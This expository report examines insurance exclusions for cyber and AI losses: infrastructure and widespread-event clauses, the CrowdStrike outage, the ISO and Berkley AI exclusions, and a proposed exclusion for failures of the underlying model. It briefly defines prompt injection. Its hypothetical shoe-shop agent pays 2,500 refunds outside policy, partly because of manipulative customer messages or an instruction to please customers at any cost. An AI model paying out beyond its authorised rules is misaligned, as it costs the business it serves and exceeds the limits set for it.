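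Adding LMA 5401 to a cyber policy would remove most of the cover the customer is paying for. Cyber insurers instead exclude failures of certain services that many customers depend on. The Beazley form excludes loss from failures of "power, utility, mechanical or telecommunications (including internet) infrastructure or services" that the policyholder does not directly operate. It treats satellite failures the same way.

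The exclusion applies whatever caused the failure. If an AI agent, a storm or a foreign attack shuts down a power grid, the insurer only has to show that the grid failed and that the policyholder did not operate it. The wording excludes catastrophic failures only because it excludes all outside failures of this kind, whatever their size. A digger that cuts one street's internet cable could trigger it, as could a national blackout.

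Munich Re's *What if a major cyber attack strikes critical infrastructure?* counts internet service providers and the Domain Name System, which converts web addresses into the numbers computers use, as critical infrastructure. Other insurers define it differently. A survey of the market's clauses by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re (2026) found significant inconsistencies.

The firm also modelled how much the wording of exclusions affects the industry's loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, in a year bad enough to occur about once in fifty. The ratio was 76% with no relevant exclusions and 61% under the broadest reading of them, a relative fall of about 20% (Global Reinsurance, 2026). The figures are only directional, but they suggest that even very broad infrastructure exclusions would leave insurers with most of the losses in such a year.

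AI services fall near an already unclear part of the boundary between covered and excluded failures. Insurers usually intend cyber policies to cover cloud outages, but the exclusions do not always distinguish cloud services from telecommunications. Britain has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure since 2024, which could encourage insurers to treat them that way too.

A business may also need to know how its AI supplier failed. Beazley's form covers a "dependent system failure", an unplanned interruption of computers run by a contracted supplier. This cover could apply if the supplier's AI model went offline for two days, but two days of wrong answers from a model that stayed online would not be an interruption of the supplier's computers.

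### Counting the victims

Houston Casualty Company's *Widespread Event Exclusion* (2026) bars claims from a hacking attack if related attacks have hit "150 other persons holding this insurance coverage" with the same insurer. Attacks are related if they share an actor, method, vulnerability or affected vendor, and they count if the victims discovered them, or should have, within 90 days of the first discovery. Attacks do not count if they trick a customer into taking a further step, as many frauds do.

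This comes much closer to accumulation than the exclusions for war or disease do, because it measures how many of the insurer's own policies are affected. The insurer can count those policies from its own files, so it has much of the evidence that an adjuster handling a single bakery's claim would lack.

A policyholder such as a bakery cannot see how many other customers its insurer has or which of them suffered the same attack. The clause allows "any available evidence", including news reports and forensic firms' findings, but it names no independent person to do the count. Two bakeries hit by the same malware could also get different results because one bought its policy from a large insurer and the other from a small one.

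Timing makes the exclusion harder to apply. Suppose 40 customers report an attack in the first week and another 120 over the next two months. The insurer cannot prove in the first week that the exclusion applies. It may pay early claims and refuse later ones, which would favor customers who reported quickly, or it may delay all of them.

Chubb divides cyber incidents into "limited-impact" and "widespread" events, and sets separate limits, retentions (the part of a loss that the customer bears first) and coinsurance (the customer's share of the rest) for widespread events. Chubb's *Widespread Events* (2021) lists NotPetya and a 2020 cloud outage in Virginia among its examples. If an insurer has 1,000 customers with $1 million limits, an event that affects them all could cost it $1 billion. A separate limit of $100,000 for widespread events would reduce the maximum to $100 million while still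 leaving every customer with some cover.

The Lloyd's Market Association lists wordings of both kinds. It encourages insurers that grant limited cover for widespread events to monitor their limits, because the cover can still accumulate.

### CrowdStrike's missing input

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors Windows computers for attacks. Falcon runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can stop the whole machine. The update made Falcon look for a twenty-first value, but another part of the program supplied a list of only twenty. Falcon tried to read memory past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

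CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing whenever they restarted. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $540 million to $1.1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, put the worldwide loss to cyber insurers at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. The estimates cover different groups of companies, so they are not directly comparable. Allianz Commercial (2026) notes only that estimates of the total cost run as high as billions of dollars.

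Waiting periods are one reason insurers paid so little of the losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. A cyber policy usually pays for lost income only after an outage has lasted a set time. BFL Canada's *2024 Crowdstrike Outage* reports that the usual wait is 8 to 24 hours and that most of the losses occurred within the first 8 to 24 hours.

These waiting periods protect insurers much less in a long outage. A business that loses $20,000 for every hour its computers are down, and whose policy has a 12-hour waiting period, loses $400,000 in a 20-hour outage. The insurer pays for eight of those hours, or $160,000. If the outage lasts ten days, the insurer pays for 228 hours, or $4.56 million. The longer outage lasts 12 times as long but costs the insurer 28.5 times as much, assuming the policy limit is high enough.

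Private insurers could carry the losses from the CrowdStrike outage, so it was not a catastrophe in the sense that matters for an exclusion. But it spread as widely as one, and might have become one if the repair had taken longer. The cause was a faulty update, not an attack or AI, and faulty updates are a standard example of the ordinary software failure that businesses want to keep insured.

The exclusions meant for cyber catastrophes would mostly not have applied to the Falcon failure. Falcon ran on customers' own computers and was not a utility, so Beazley's infrastructure exclusion would probably not have applied. Houston Casualty's exclusion requires a hacking attack, and a cyber war clause requires a state's involvement. Chubb's approach might have applied, depending on the policy wording, because its summary includes the failure of a widely used platform as well as an attack on one.

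If an AI coding agent had written the faulty update, the same computers would have crashed and the same airlines would have cancelled the same flights. An AI exclusion would treat that case differently from the real one because of whether AI wrote the code, a fact in CrowdStrike's development records, which an airline's insurer has no contractual right to see. A broad enough exclusion might also apply to the real event. CrowdStrike marketed Falcon as "AI-native" and used machine learning in it to detect malware, so an insurer could argue that the loss arose from a product that contained AI.

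### Abraham and Schwarcz's warning

Three years before the outage, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *Courting Disaster* (2021) that cyber insurers were underestimating the risk of a catastrophe. The insurers' policies did little to exclude one, although property insurers had long excluded flood, war and nuclear accidents.

Cyber insurers had a harder drafting problem. A property insurer can exclude flood and still sell useful cover for fire, because a customer can tell the two apart. Catastrophic malware may enter through the same weakness and lock the same files as ordinary malware. Excluding malware would remove the cover that people buy the policy for. An insurer that introduces a broad exclusion alone may also lose customers to rivals that have not.

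Chubb's *A better way to define and insure systemic cyber events* argues that a clear definition is possible. It defines a systemic event as one caused by a single act with potentially broad effects, and argues that clear wording can reduce litigation and let insurers offer more capacity. Chubb has an interest in the argument because it sells policies on this basis, but its product shows that an insurer can treat widespread losses separately and still cover them.

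The definition works well for CrowdStrike, where one company sent out one faulty update. It would work less well for an AI model that gave thousands of businesses slightly different bad advice over six months. Each answer might be a separate act, or the release of the model might be the single act behind all of them. The judges in *FCA v Arch* foresaw a similar problem in deciding which Covid cases belonged to the same outbreak.

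Abraham and Schwarcz's argument applies at least as strongly to AI. The same failure may misprice one order or a million, so a definition based on cause cannot separate the two cases. A definition based on the number of losses would separate them, but it would also exclude a disaster like CrowdStrike's, in which AI played no part.

### Computer exclusions and the four requirements

The year-2000 fault is the easiest of these triggers to observe, because both sides could run the same test. The harmful purpose that CL 380 requires is often visible in the malware. A computer's involvement is also easy to see, but under LMA 5401 the parties may still have to decide whether the computer's bad output was an error.

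Proof at claim time is easiest for infrastructure failures, which usually become public quickly, and hardest after a fire that destroys the controller. Houston Casualty can count its own claims, but it may need up to 90 days to know the total, and its customers cannot easily check it.

Losses from ordinary software failures stayed covered under the year-2000 exclusions, which applied to only one fault, and they stay covered under CL 380 because ordinary users do not intend harm. LMA 5401 excludes many of these losses from property policies, which may be acceptable if the customer can buy the missing cover elsewhere. An AI exclusion in a cyber policy would be harder to justify on that basis, because the cyber policy is often where the customer was supposed to get that cover.

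Regulators have been surprisingly receptive to computer exclusions. Most American states approved the year-2000 property exclusion, and British regulators demanded that insurers either cover cyber losses or exclude them. Courts may be less receptive as more equipment contains computers. If a factory's locks, lights, ovens and sprinklers all have microcontrollers, an "all-risk" policy with IUA 01-081 attached excludes so much that it begins to resemble the "no-risk" policy that worried the judges in *Howell*.

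## The generative AI and absolute AI exclusions

Computer exclusions apply to AI only because AI runs on computers. Since 2025, American insurers have also been writing exclusions that name AI. The two leading forms come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which also wrote the standard virus exclusion, and W. R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer. Both define the excluded peril as a kind of technology, so they apply in the same way whether the loss is a single minor injury or a national disaster.

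### One sentence and a definition

ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk, filed its forms with the states in July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to attach them. The forms change commercial general liability insurance, the basic liability policy for businesses. Coverage A of that policy pays for bodily injury and property damage that the business causes to others. Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and some copyright infringement in advertisements.

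| Form | Cover it changes | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for products and completed work, uses one sentence to exclude injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. It defines generative AI as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for Coverage B, has the same definition.

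The loss only has to arise out of generative AI itself. The sentence doesn't require anyone to have used the AI, the AI to have been at fault, or the loss to reach a certain size.

Suppose a bakery has a chatbot on its website. An employee forgets to enter walnuts in the ingredient list for the carrot cake, the chatbot repeats the list, and a customer has an allergic reaction. A general liability policy would normally cover the injury. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, although the chatbot made no mistake. The insurer could argue the same if the chatbot belonged to a delivery company.

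The bakery might still win coverage. Policyholders' lawyers argue in Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that courts have ruled that insurers must cover an injury despite similar causal wording when it could have happened without the excluded conduct. If the bakery's printed label also left out the walnuts, the customer could have been hurt even without the chatbot.

Building contractors face the same uncertainty. In Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, says the exclusion could apply if a contractor uses AI for even a single estimate or design decision and that work contributes to a later claim.

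The ISO forms change only general liability insurance, which does not usually cover purely financial losses, such as those caused when a chatbot quotes the wrong price or a scheduling tool double-books a warehouse. A business that insures against those losses under a cyber or professional policy keeps that cover unless that policy has its own AI exclusion.

### Use by any person or entity

Berkley's form, PC 51380, is for directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability insurance, and fiduciary insurance, which protects the people who run employee benefit plans. In their paper on the insurability of AI, Leung and colleagues say that Berkley filed the form in late 2025. But the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth printed the whole exclusion in May 2025, in the National Law Review article *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley had therefore introduced the wording by May,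 and late 2025 can at most be when it filed the form with some states.

The exclusion applies to claims that arise from AI if "any person or entity" used, deployed or developed it, or allegedly did so. Several of its listed examples do not require the policyholder to have used AI, such as failing to detect content that somebody else made with AI. If a client gives an accountant forged invoices and the accountant misses the forgery, the professional liability insurer would ordinarily defend the accountant. Under PC 51380, the insurer can refuse if the forger used an image generator, but not if the forger made the invoices without AI.

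Another example is inadequate AI policies or training. A firm that bans AI could still lose cover because it never trained its staff to recognise it.

The form also excludes claims over a company's statements about its AI plans and its assessments of the threat that AI poses to its business, including from competitors. If shareholders sue a publisher's directors for predicting that chatbots would not hurt sales, the insurer can refuse to pay even though no AI system malfunctioned. Such claims have little in common with the correlated failures that worry insurers, and a company could face one without owning any AI.

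Berkley took most of its definition from the description of an "AI system" that the OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, agreed on in 2023 for use in laws and regulations. The exclusion defines AI as any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as predictions, content, recommendations and decisions that can influence a physical or virtual environment. Berkley added that this includes, "without limitation", systems that generate synthetic text, images and other content.

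A definition this broad causes less trouble in a law than in an exclusion. The European Union's AI Act starts with a very similar definition but places most of its heavier duties on a smaller group of high-risk systems. Berkley's exclusion makes no such distinction, so everything that meets the definition loses cover.

Hopkins used Berkley's definition, word for word, as the specimen in his April 2026 talk to the Lloyd's Market Association's wordings forum, and presented nearly the same list of excluded claims.

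### A spam filter, a thermostat, a spreadsheet and a manual

The two definitions give different answers for quite ordinary tools. No court has applied either, so the table shows the more likely readings.

| Tool | ISO's definition | Berkley's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter that learned from old email | Probably outside | Inside |
| Thermostat controller with a fixed setting | Outside | Probably outside |
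| Thermostat controller that learns when people are home | Probably outside | Inside |
| Spreadsheet that adds 5% to last year's sales | Outside | Probably outside |
| Spreadsheet that fits a trend line to past sales | Probably outside | Arguably inside |
| Language model that drafts a product manual | Inside | Inside |

The spam filter is a learning system trained on data, so it meets the first half of ISO's definition. The parties would dispute whether the label "junk" is a "response" that the filter has created. A judge who reads exclusions narrowly would probably decide that it isn't, because the form is called an exclusion for generative AI and its examples are text, images, audio, video and code. The insurer has a much easier argument under Berkley's wording, since the filter infers from each message whether to block it, and blocking email influences a virtual environment.

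ISO's definition depends on what a system can do, not on what the business uses it for. Many companies now build mail filters on language models. A language model that only sorts mail can still write an essay, so a filter built on one probably falls within the definition, while an older filter doing the same job falls outside it. The business may not know which kind of filter it has.

A thermostat controller that switches the heating on below 19 degrees follows a rule that a person wrote. Calling that inference would be a stretch, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act says that systems following only human-written rules are not AI. Berkley's exclusion has no such statement. A controller that infers from past behaviour when to warm the building is making decisions that affect a physical environment.

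Berkley's definition of AI might cover even a spreadsheet forecast. Gale, in *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, notes that a statistical model might qualify. Adding 5% to last year's figure is just arithmetic, but a spreadsheet can also fit a trend line to past data and use it to predict future figures. Businesses have made forecasts this way for decades without calling it AI. If shareholders sued a company's directors for relying on such a forecast, the insurer could at least argue that AI was involved.

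A manufacturer might ask a language model to draft the instructions for a pressure cooker. If the draft leaves out a warning about opening the lid and a customer is scalded, CG 35 08 probably applies because the model created the text. If an employee had made the same omission, the insurer would pay. The cooker is equally dangerous either way, and the insurer may need the manufacturer's old drafts to find out whether the model or an employee wrote the page.

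### Definitions that fail on their own terms

Other insurers have drafted their own definitions, and Gale found that some did not make sense. Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". The definition is circular, so a court would have to look elsewhere for the term's ordinary meaning and would normally resolve any remaining doubt against the insurer.

Philadelphia Insurance withdrew a filing that defined generative AI as the content an AI tool generates. Under that definition, an AI-generated picture in a brochure is generative AI, but the program that produced it is not. It was also unclear whether the tool had to be generative.

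Cincinnati Financial's definition of "artificial intelligence" begins broadly, with technology that lets machines mimic human thinking or learning, and continues with the OECD's wording. But it ends with a phrase about generating synthetic content, which seems to limit the whole definition to generative AI. The company told Gale that it had nothing to add to its filings.

Some exclusions name specific AI products, and these examples can quickly become outdated. Policyholder Pulse reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has excluded claims "in any way involving" generative AI, with a definition that mentions ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E. Google renamed Bard in February 2024, but this does not weaken the exclusion because the list is only illustrative.

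The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* quotes a narrower endorsement from an unnamed American insurer, which excludes content that the policyholder creates or posts for a third party using generative AI. An advertising agency would lose cover for an AI-written campaign but presumably not for an accident involving an AI-controlled door. The article criticises the endorsement and presents a definition like the EU's as more promising. Hunton's lawyers thought Berkley's wording, which is very similar to the EU's, would confuse the brokers, claims handlers and judges who have to apply it. Both views can be right, because regulators with technical staff can apply a definition that a claims adjuster cannot.

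### Three exclusions or thirty-nine

Leung and colleagues tried to measure how much these forms exclude. They took 55 threats from published catalogues of AI security risks, including hallucination, poisoned training data and deepfake fraud. They compared each threat with 26 insurance items (14 that offer AI cover, six existing types of policy and six exclusions), which gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently marked each combination as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position. They used language models to help find and check sources, discussed their disagreements, and chose the more cautious answer when they could not agree.

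The study found three threats excluded by the ISO forms and 39 by PC 51380. The gap is partly due to the method, because the coders marked a threat as excluded by the ISO forms only if the published wording captured it directly. Leung and colleagues warn that a literal reading of "arising out of" could exclude a much larger part of the list, and that practitioners should expect the forms to exclude more threats than the study counted. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. Any resulting injury would seem to arise out of generative AI, however the study classified the threat.

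Although the 39 threats are 71% of the total, that percentage doesn't measure their share of the risk, because several threats overlap and some are far more common than others. The codes are based on insurers' public statements, since nobody has tested how the policies would pay.

The study puts the failure of a foundation model in its own category, separate from the threats that insurers actively exclude. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which many other products are built, so its failure could affect thousands of policyholders at once. PC 51380 does not name this threat, but read literally, the form would exclude every resulting claim, because each would involve somebody's use of AI. It would also exclude all the small AI claims unrelated to the failure. Some insurers may prefer an exclusion limited to foundation model failures.

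### Why insurers want the exclusions

Insurers have little loss history to price AI risk, and one error can repeat very quickly. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line that approves a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of a single bad unit.

The example illustrates the insurers' concern well, but the ISO forms may not exclude the loss it describes. A vision system that passes or rejects parts works much like a spam filter. It creates no text or images, so the manufacturer could argue that CG 40 47 doesn't apply. Yet the same manufacturer might lose cover for a single injury caused by a mistake in an AI-drafted leaflet.

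Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, told Gale that businesses have used AI for decades and that insurers had reported distinctive risks from generative AI. Limiting the exclusion to generative AI left older, more familiar tools outside it, along with some prominent risks, such as hiring software that discriminates.

Lam argues more broadly in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) that if underwriters cannot exclude an exposure they have not priced, they may refuse to insure the business at all. A restaurant that loses its cover for chatbot-related injuries is better off than one with no liability insurance. This is a reasonable argument for making an exclusion available, but it doesn't show that the exclusion has to be as broad as these.

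Insurers can also point to specialists that sell some of the missing cover. Testudo, which is backed by Lloyd's, offers a policy for claims of injury, property damage, financial loss, defamation and copyright infringement caused by AI outputs. The policy is aimed at companies that use AI from vendors, and at launch Testudo would not insure developers or firms that customise models for sale, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", a trade association for independent insurance agents. Testudo's co-founder told the association that 95% of insurers would adopt ISO's exclusions immediately, though Testudo had a commercial interest in that prediction because it was about to sell replacement cover.

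The market for standalone AI insurance is still small. Armilla, a specialist provider, raised its maximum cover to $25 million in January 2026. Trades Coverage found no standalone AI product for contractors from an admitted insurer, which is one licensed by a state that also supervises its policy forms. By contrast, businesses could already buy cyber insurance when insurers excluded cyber losses from general liability policies.

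The specialists may not be covering the most common losses either. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared their 55 threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model's accuracy decays as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Incident reports contain little information about how much losses cost, however, and drift may go unreported.

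### Confusion, and cover that disappears

Critics object mainly to the breadth of the exclusions. Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, replaces "artificial intelligence" with "a computer or computers" in Berkley's exclusion and asks the reader to imagine the resulting policy. Nobody would buy it, because almost all work involves a computer. Harrington expects AI to become just as hard to avoid, and an absolute exclusion would then remove nearly all the cover.

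The objection that an exclusion makes cover illusory is stronger for some policyholders than for others. A plumber who uses AI only as an email assistant still has plenty of cover for burst pipes with CG 40 47 attached to the policy. A company that sells an AI service and buys professional liability insurance with PC 51380 attached may have almost no cover left.

The broker Marsh joined the critics in October 2026. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that where AI is an evolution of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. Studer was not certain that any risk is unique to AI, but he was open to the possibility.

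Marsh represents buyers, who want broad cover, but Studer's point about causation is hard to dismiss. An employee's omission, a chatbot's answer and a walnut all contributed to the allergic customer's injury, and the exclusion does not specify how much the chatbot must have contributed for it to apply. Doyle also said there had been very few claims so far, which suggests the exclusions are premature but also explains why insurers cannot price the risk.

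Lawyers for policyholders advise them to negotiate. *“A-Eye” on Coverage* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, suggests that they try to remove phrases such as "arising out of" and add carve-outs for incidental use, negligence, bodily injury and property damage. The carve-out for injury and damage would leave CG 40 47 excluding little more than CG 40 48 does. A carve-out for incidental use seems closer to what an ordinary business needs, but the insurer and the business would have to agree on what counts as incidental, and in California the business would probably have to prove that its use qualified.

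Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that aggressive exclusions could make policies less attractive and that some insurers may charge more for AI risk instead of excluding it. Hopkins lists questions an insurer could ask before setting that price, including who checks the AI's output and what training they have had.

### Regulators approve and courts have yet to rule

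State regulators have rarely rejected the exclusions. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports figures from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurance filings. In the first few months of 2026, regulators approved over 41% of the generative AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1%. The figures don't account for the rest, some of which may have been pending or in states that don't require approval. Insuraviews' presenters had expected more rejections because the exclusions are so new.

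The few rejections had four main causes:

- the exclusion was too broad
- the definition of generative AI was missing or inadequate
- the form said that the insurer had no duty to defend the policyholder
- the exclusion conflicted with a new state law on AI

Frederick Mutual's circular definition seems vulnerable to the second objection. The first might apply to PC 51380, though the published figures do not show which forms regulators rejected.

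By July 31, 2026, Trades Coverage had counted 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force. It found none in Minnesota. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, wrote that insurers had won approval in all 50 states, but Trades Coverage's count is probably more reliable because it comes from the filings.

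*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed ISO's forms or their own equivalents by April. The headline overstates the data, because the 2,369 records are filings, not policies. An insurer can file a form without using it yet, or attach it only to the policies of customers that look risky. Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain these forms.

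About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a business has used up its primary liability cover. An exclusion that appears only in these policies separates large losses from small ones without defining either. Suppose a manufacturer has $1 million of primary cover and $10 million of excess cover, and only the excess policy excludes AI. An AI-related claim for $600,000 is fully insured, but only the first $1 million of an $8 million claim is covered. This limits what insurers pay for a disaster at one company. It does much less to limit accumulation, since 1,000 manufacturers with $1 million claims would still cost the primary insurers $1 billion. Insuraviews expects the exclusions to spread to primary policies.

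As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the scope of an AI exclusion. *Beyond Privacy and Regulation*, by the policyholder law firm SDV, lists the reach of ISO's exclusion among the open questions in AI injury claims, along with whether harm by AI counts as an "occurrence", the accident that a general liability policy requires.

Insurers may sometimes win on the older ground that the harm was not accidental. A Delaware judge decided that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of lawsuits over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram, because the lawsuits described deliberate acts rather than accidents, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026). The ruling did not depend on an AI exclusion, and a developer that faces claims over a chatbot's deliberate design could lose its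 cover in the same way.

The first disputes over an AI exclusion may well concern legal costs. An American liability insurer generally has to defend an entire lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. If a plaintiff blames both a chatbot and an untrained employee, the insurer could therefore have to pay for lawyers despite CG 40 47. Policyholder Pulse adds that the new exclusions may help businesses with older policies. A business whose 2023 policy had no AI exclusion can argue that the policy covered AI, because otherwise the insurer would not have needed to add an exclusion in 2026.

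### Technology triggers and the four requirements

An insurer and a policyholder can usually agree that a chatbot or an image generator is AI, so the trigger is easy to observe when the tool is visible. It is much harder to observe when the AI is inside another product. A business may not know whether its spam filter contains a language model, and the vendor may be the only one who does. Berkley's definition mostly avoids this question because it includes spam filters with or without a language model, but it raises the question of whether trend lines and thermostats also count as AI.

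When a claim arrives, whether the insurer can prove that AI was used depends on the records. The bakery probably has a log of its chatbot's answer about the carrot cake, but the pressure cooker company may have deleted its drafts. Berkley's exclusion also applies to the "alleged" use of AI, so a lawsuit that blames AI may be enough to trigger it. But an injured person has a good reason to leave AI out of the complaint, since a defendant without insurance may be unable to pay. Insurers may get better evidence from application forms that ask customers how they use AI.

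Both exclusions are too broad to leave ordinary losses covered. ISO's forms preserve cover for many older kinds of software, and they apply to policies that never insured outages or pricing errors. But within those policies, they exclude one person's allergic reaction as well as a mass injury. PC 51380 excludes even more, including an accountant's failure to spot a forgery.

The exclusions may also leave insurers covering many of the losses from an AI catastrophe. If an AI failure burned down factories or stopped payments, many of the claims would fall under property and cyber policies, which neither exclusion changes. If the system that failed creates no content, the ISO generative AI exclusions might not apply to the liability claims either.

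Regulators have accepted the ISO approach with little resistance, but courts have not yet ruled on it. CG 40 47 identifies the excluded peril plainly, as the successful virus exclusions did, and a judge could enforce it against a bakery that uses one chatbot while leaving the bakery with meaningful coverage. An accounting firm that runs every file through AI would have a much stronger argument that PC 51380 leaves it with too little coverage, particularly if its insurer still charged the full premium.

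## A proposed exclusion for failures of the underlying AI model

The AI exclusions now on the market do not separate small losses from catastrophic ones. A narrower exclusion would apply only if the fault lay in the foundation model that a business's AI products run on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model company "upstream" of their customers, such as hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. The paper does not draft the exclusion, so the wording that would link a loss to the failure remains open.

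### Many customers, one model company

An insurer's customers may include bakeries, law firms and hospitals in a dozen countries, yet most of them may rely on the same AI model. Trout and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80% of the enterprise market. If a developer releases a faulty update, the customers that rely on its model may all make claims in the same week. The exclusion is meant to stop this accumulation of claims.

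The figure comes from a survey of about 500 American business decision-makers. The report *2025*, by Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) for the investment firm Menlo Ventures, puts Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%, or 88% altogether. Menlo has invested in Anthropic. Its later report, *2026* (2026), puts enterprise spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total.

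Another survey, from August 2026, asked 162 enterprises to name their main platform for running AI agents. OpenAI had 33%, Google 24% and Anthropic 11% (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Together that is 68% for the same three companies as in the earlier survey, though in a different order. An insurer needs to know how many of its own customers depend on the same model, and neither survey measured that. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks such figures systematically.

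A failure at one model company does not necessarily affect every business that relies on it. Each model company runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most developers of AI products keep a backup model from another company. The backup helps when the first model goes offline, but much less when that model stays online and gives plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

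Leung and colleagues argue that this kind of accumulation is harder to define than a hurricane, which comes from outside and has a measurable wind speed. A model's behaviour can change for all its users without any outside event, and there is no obvious scale for the severity of the change. They give this as one reason nobody has issued a catastrophe bond (an investment that loses money if a defined disaster happens) for AI. An outage or a withdrawn update may not correspond to insurers' losses. They still think exclusions for events at model companies are likely to appear well before any government scheme.

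AI losses could also accumulate in ways this exclusion would miss. The left-hand column below draws on the sources of accumulation that Trout and colleagues describe.

| Source of accumulation | Would a model-failure exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| A model company releases a faulty update or goes offline | Yes |
| A cloud company that hosts many AI agents goes offline | Probably not, unless the model itself stops |
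| A popular AI application has a bug | Probably not, because the model works |
| An attack works against every company's models | Arguably, if a shared weakness is a defect |
| A new model is unusually good at hacking | No, because nothing has failed |
| A court makes businesses liable for more AI errors | No |

A more capable model could therefore cause very large losses while working exactly as designed, and the exclusion would leave them all covered.

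### The comparison with a supplier's failure

Trout and colleagues compare their proposal to exclusions for contingent business interruption, the income a business loses when a supplier stops operating. If a flour mill burns down, a hundred bakeries may have to close, and none of them could have prevented the fire. An insurer can cover damage to each bakery's own ovens and exclude losses caused by the mill's closure. Cyber insurers already treat power and internet failures in much the same way.

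The comparison suits outages. A model is online or it isn't, and the large model companies publish status pages that an adjuster can check.

That comparison fits hallucinations poorly, because a model that hallucinates is still delivering answers. A closer comparison is a mill that ships contaminated flour to a bakery. If the bakery's customers fall ill, its liability insurer would ordinarily pay them and might then try to recover the money from the mill. The proposed exclusion would remove the equivalent cover for businesses that use AI models. The bakery's insurer can test leftover flour, whereas a business may have no evidence of what its model did unless someone saved the records.

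### 2,500 wrong refunds

Suppose an online shoe shop uses an AI agent to handle returns. A software vendor built the agent on a large company's model. The shop allows refunds within 30 days, but over one weekend the agent pays 2,500 refunds of $100 each for shoes that customers bought months earlier. The shop claims $250,000 under a policy that covers AI errors but excludes failures of the underlying model.

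| Possible cause | Evidence that would show it | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented a 90-day refund rule | The full text it received and produced, and repeated tests of the model alone | Yes |
| The model company changed the model on Friday | Version records, and the same test on both versions | Yes, if the change was a defect |
| The model went offline and the vendor's software switched to a weaker one | The outage notice and the vendor's record of the switch | Disputed |
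| The shop told the agent to keep customers happy at any cost | Dated copies of the instructions | No |
| The agent looked up last year's refund policy | A log of the documents it retrieved | No |
| The vendor gave the model extra training on bad examples | The vendor's training data | No |
| The shop let the agent pay refunds without approval | Permission settings and the payment log | No |
| Customers typed messages that tricked the agent | The full conversations | Disputed |

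Several of these causes can operate together. Suppose an investigator sends the model the same improper request 1,000 times without the vendor's software, and the model approves it 20 times. With the shop's instruction to keep customers happy, the model approves it 600 times out of 1,000. The instruction made the error thirty times as common, but a better model might still have rejected the request.

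Under Trout and colleagues' proposal, the adjuster would decide whether the model or the engineering around it more likely caused the failure. On these numbers, the shop should win. If the model alone had approved the request 500 times, the insurer would have a much stronger case. Either finding requires an engineer, the saved instructions and the same version of the model, which the model company may have retired.

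### Logs that nobody kept

Trout and colleagues call their exclusion "straightforward enough to draft" but admit that it is hard to apply, because without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's hallucination from a customer's configuration error. The exclusion would then only move the uncertainty from the policy to the claim. They consider it effectively unenforceable unless insurers require customers to keep the necessary records.

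Missing records usually help the policyholder, because the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. A shop that kept full logs could supply the evidence that defeats its own claim, while a competitor that kept none could still be paid. An insurer can avoid this by making logging a condition of cover, but a shop without logs might then lose its cover even for errors unrelated to the model.

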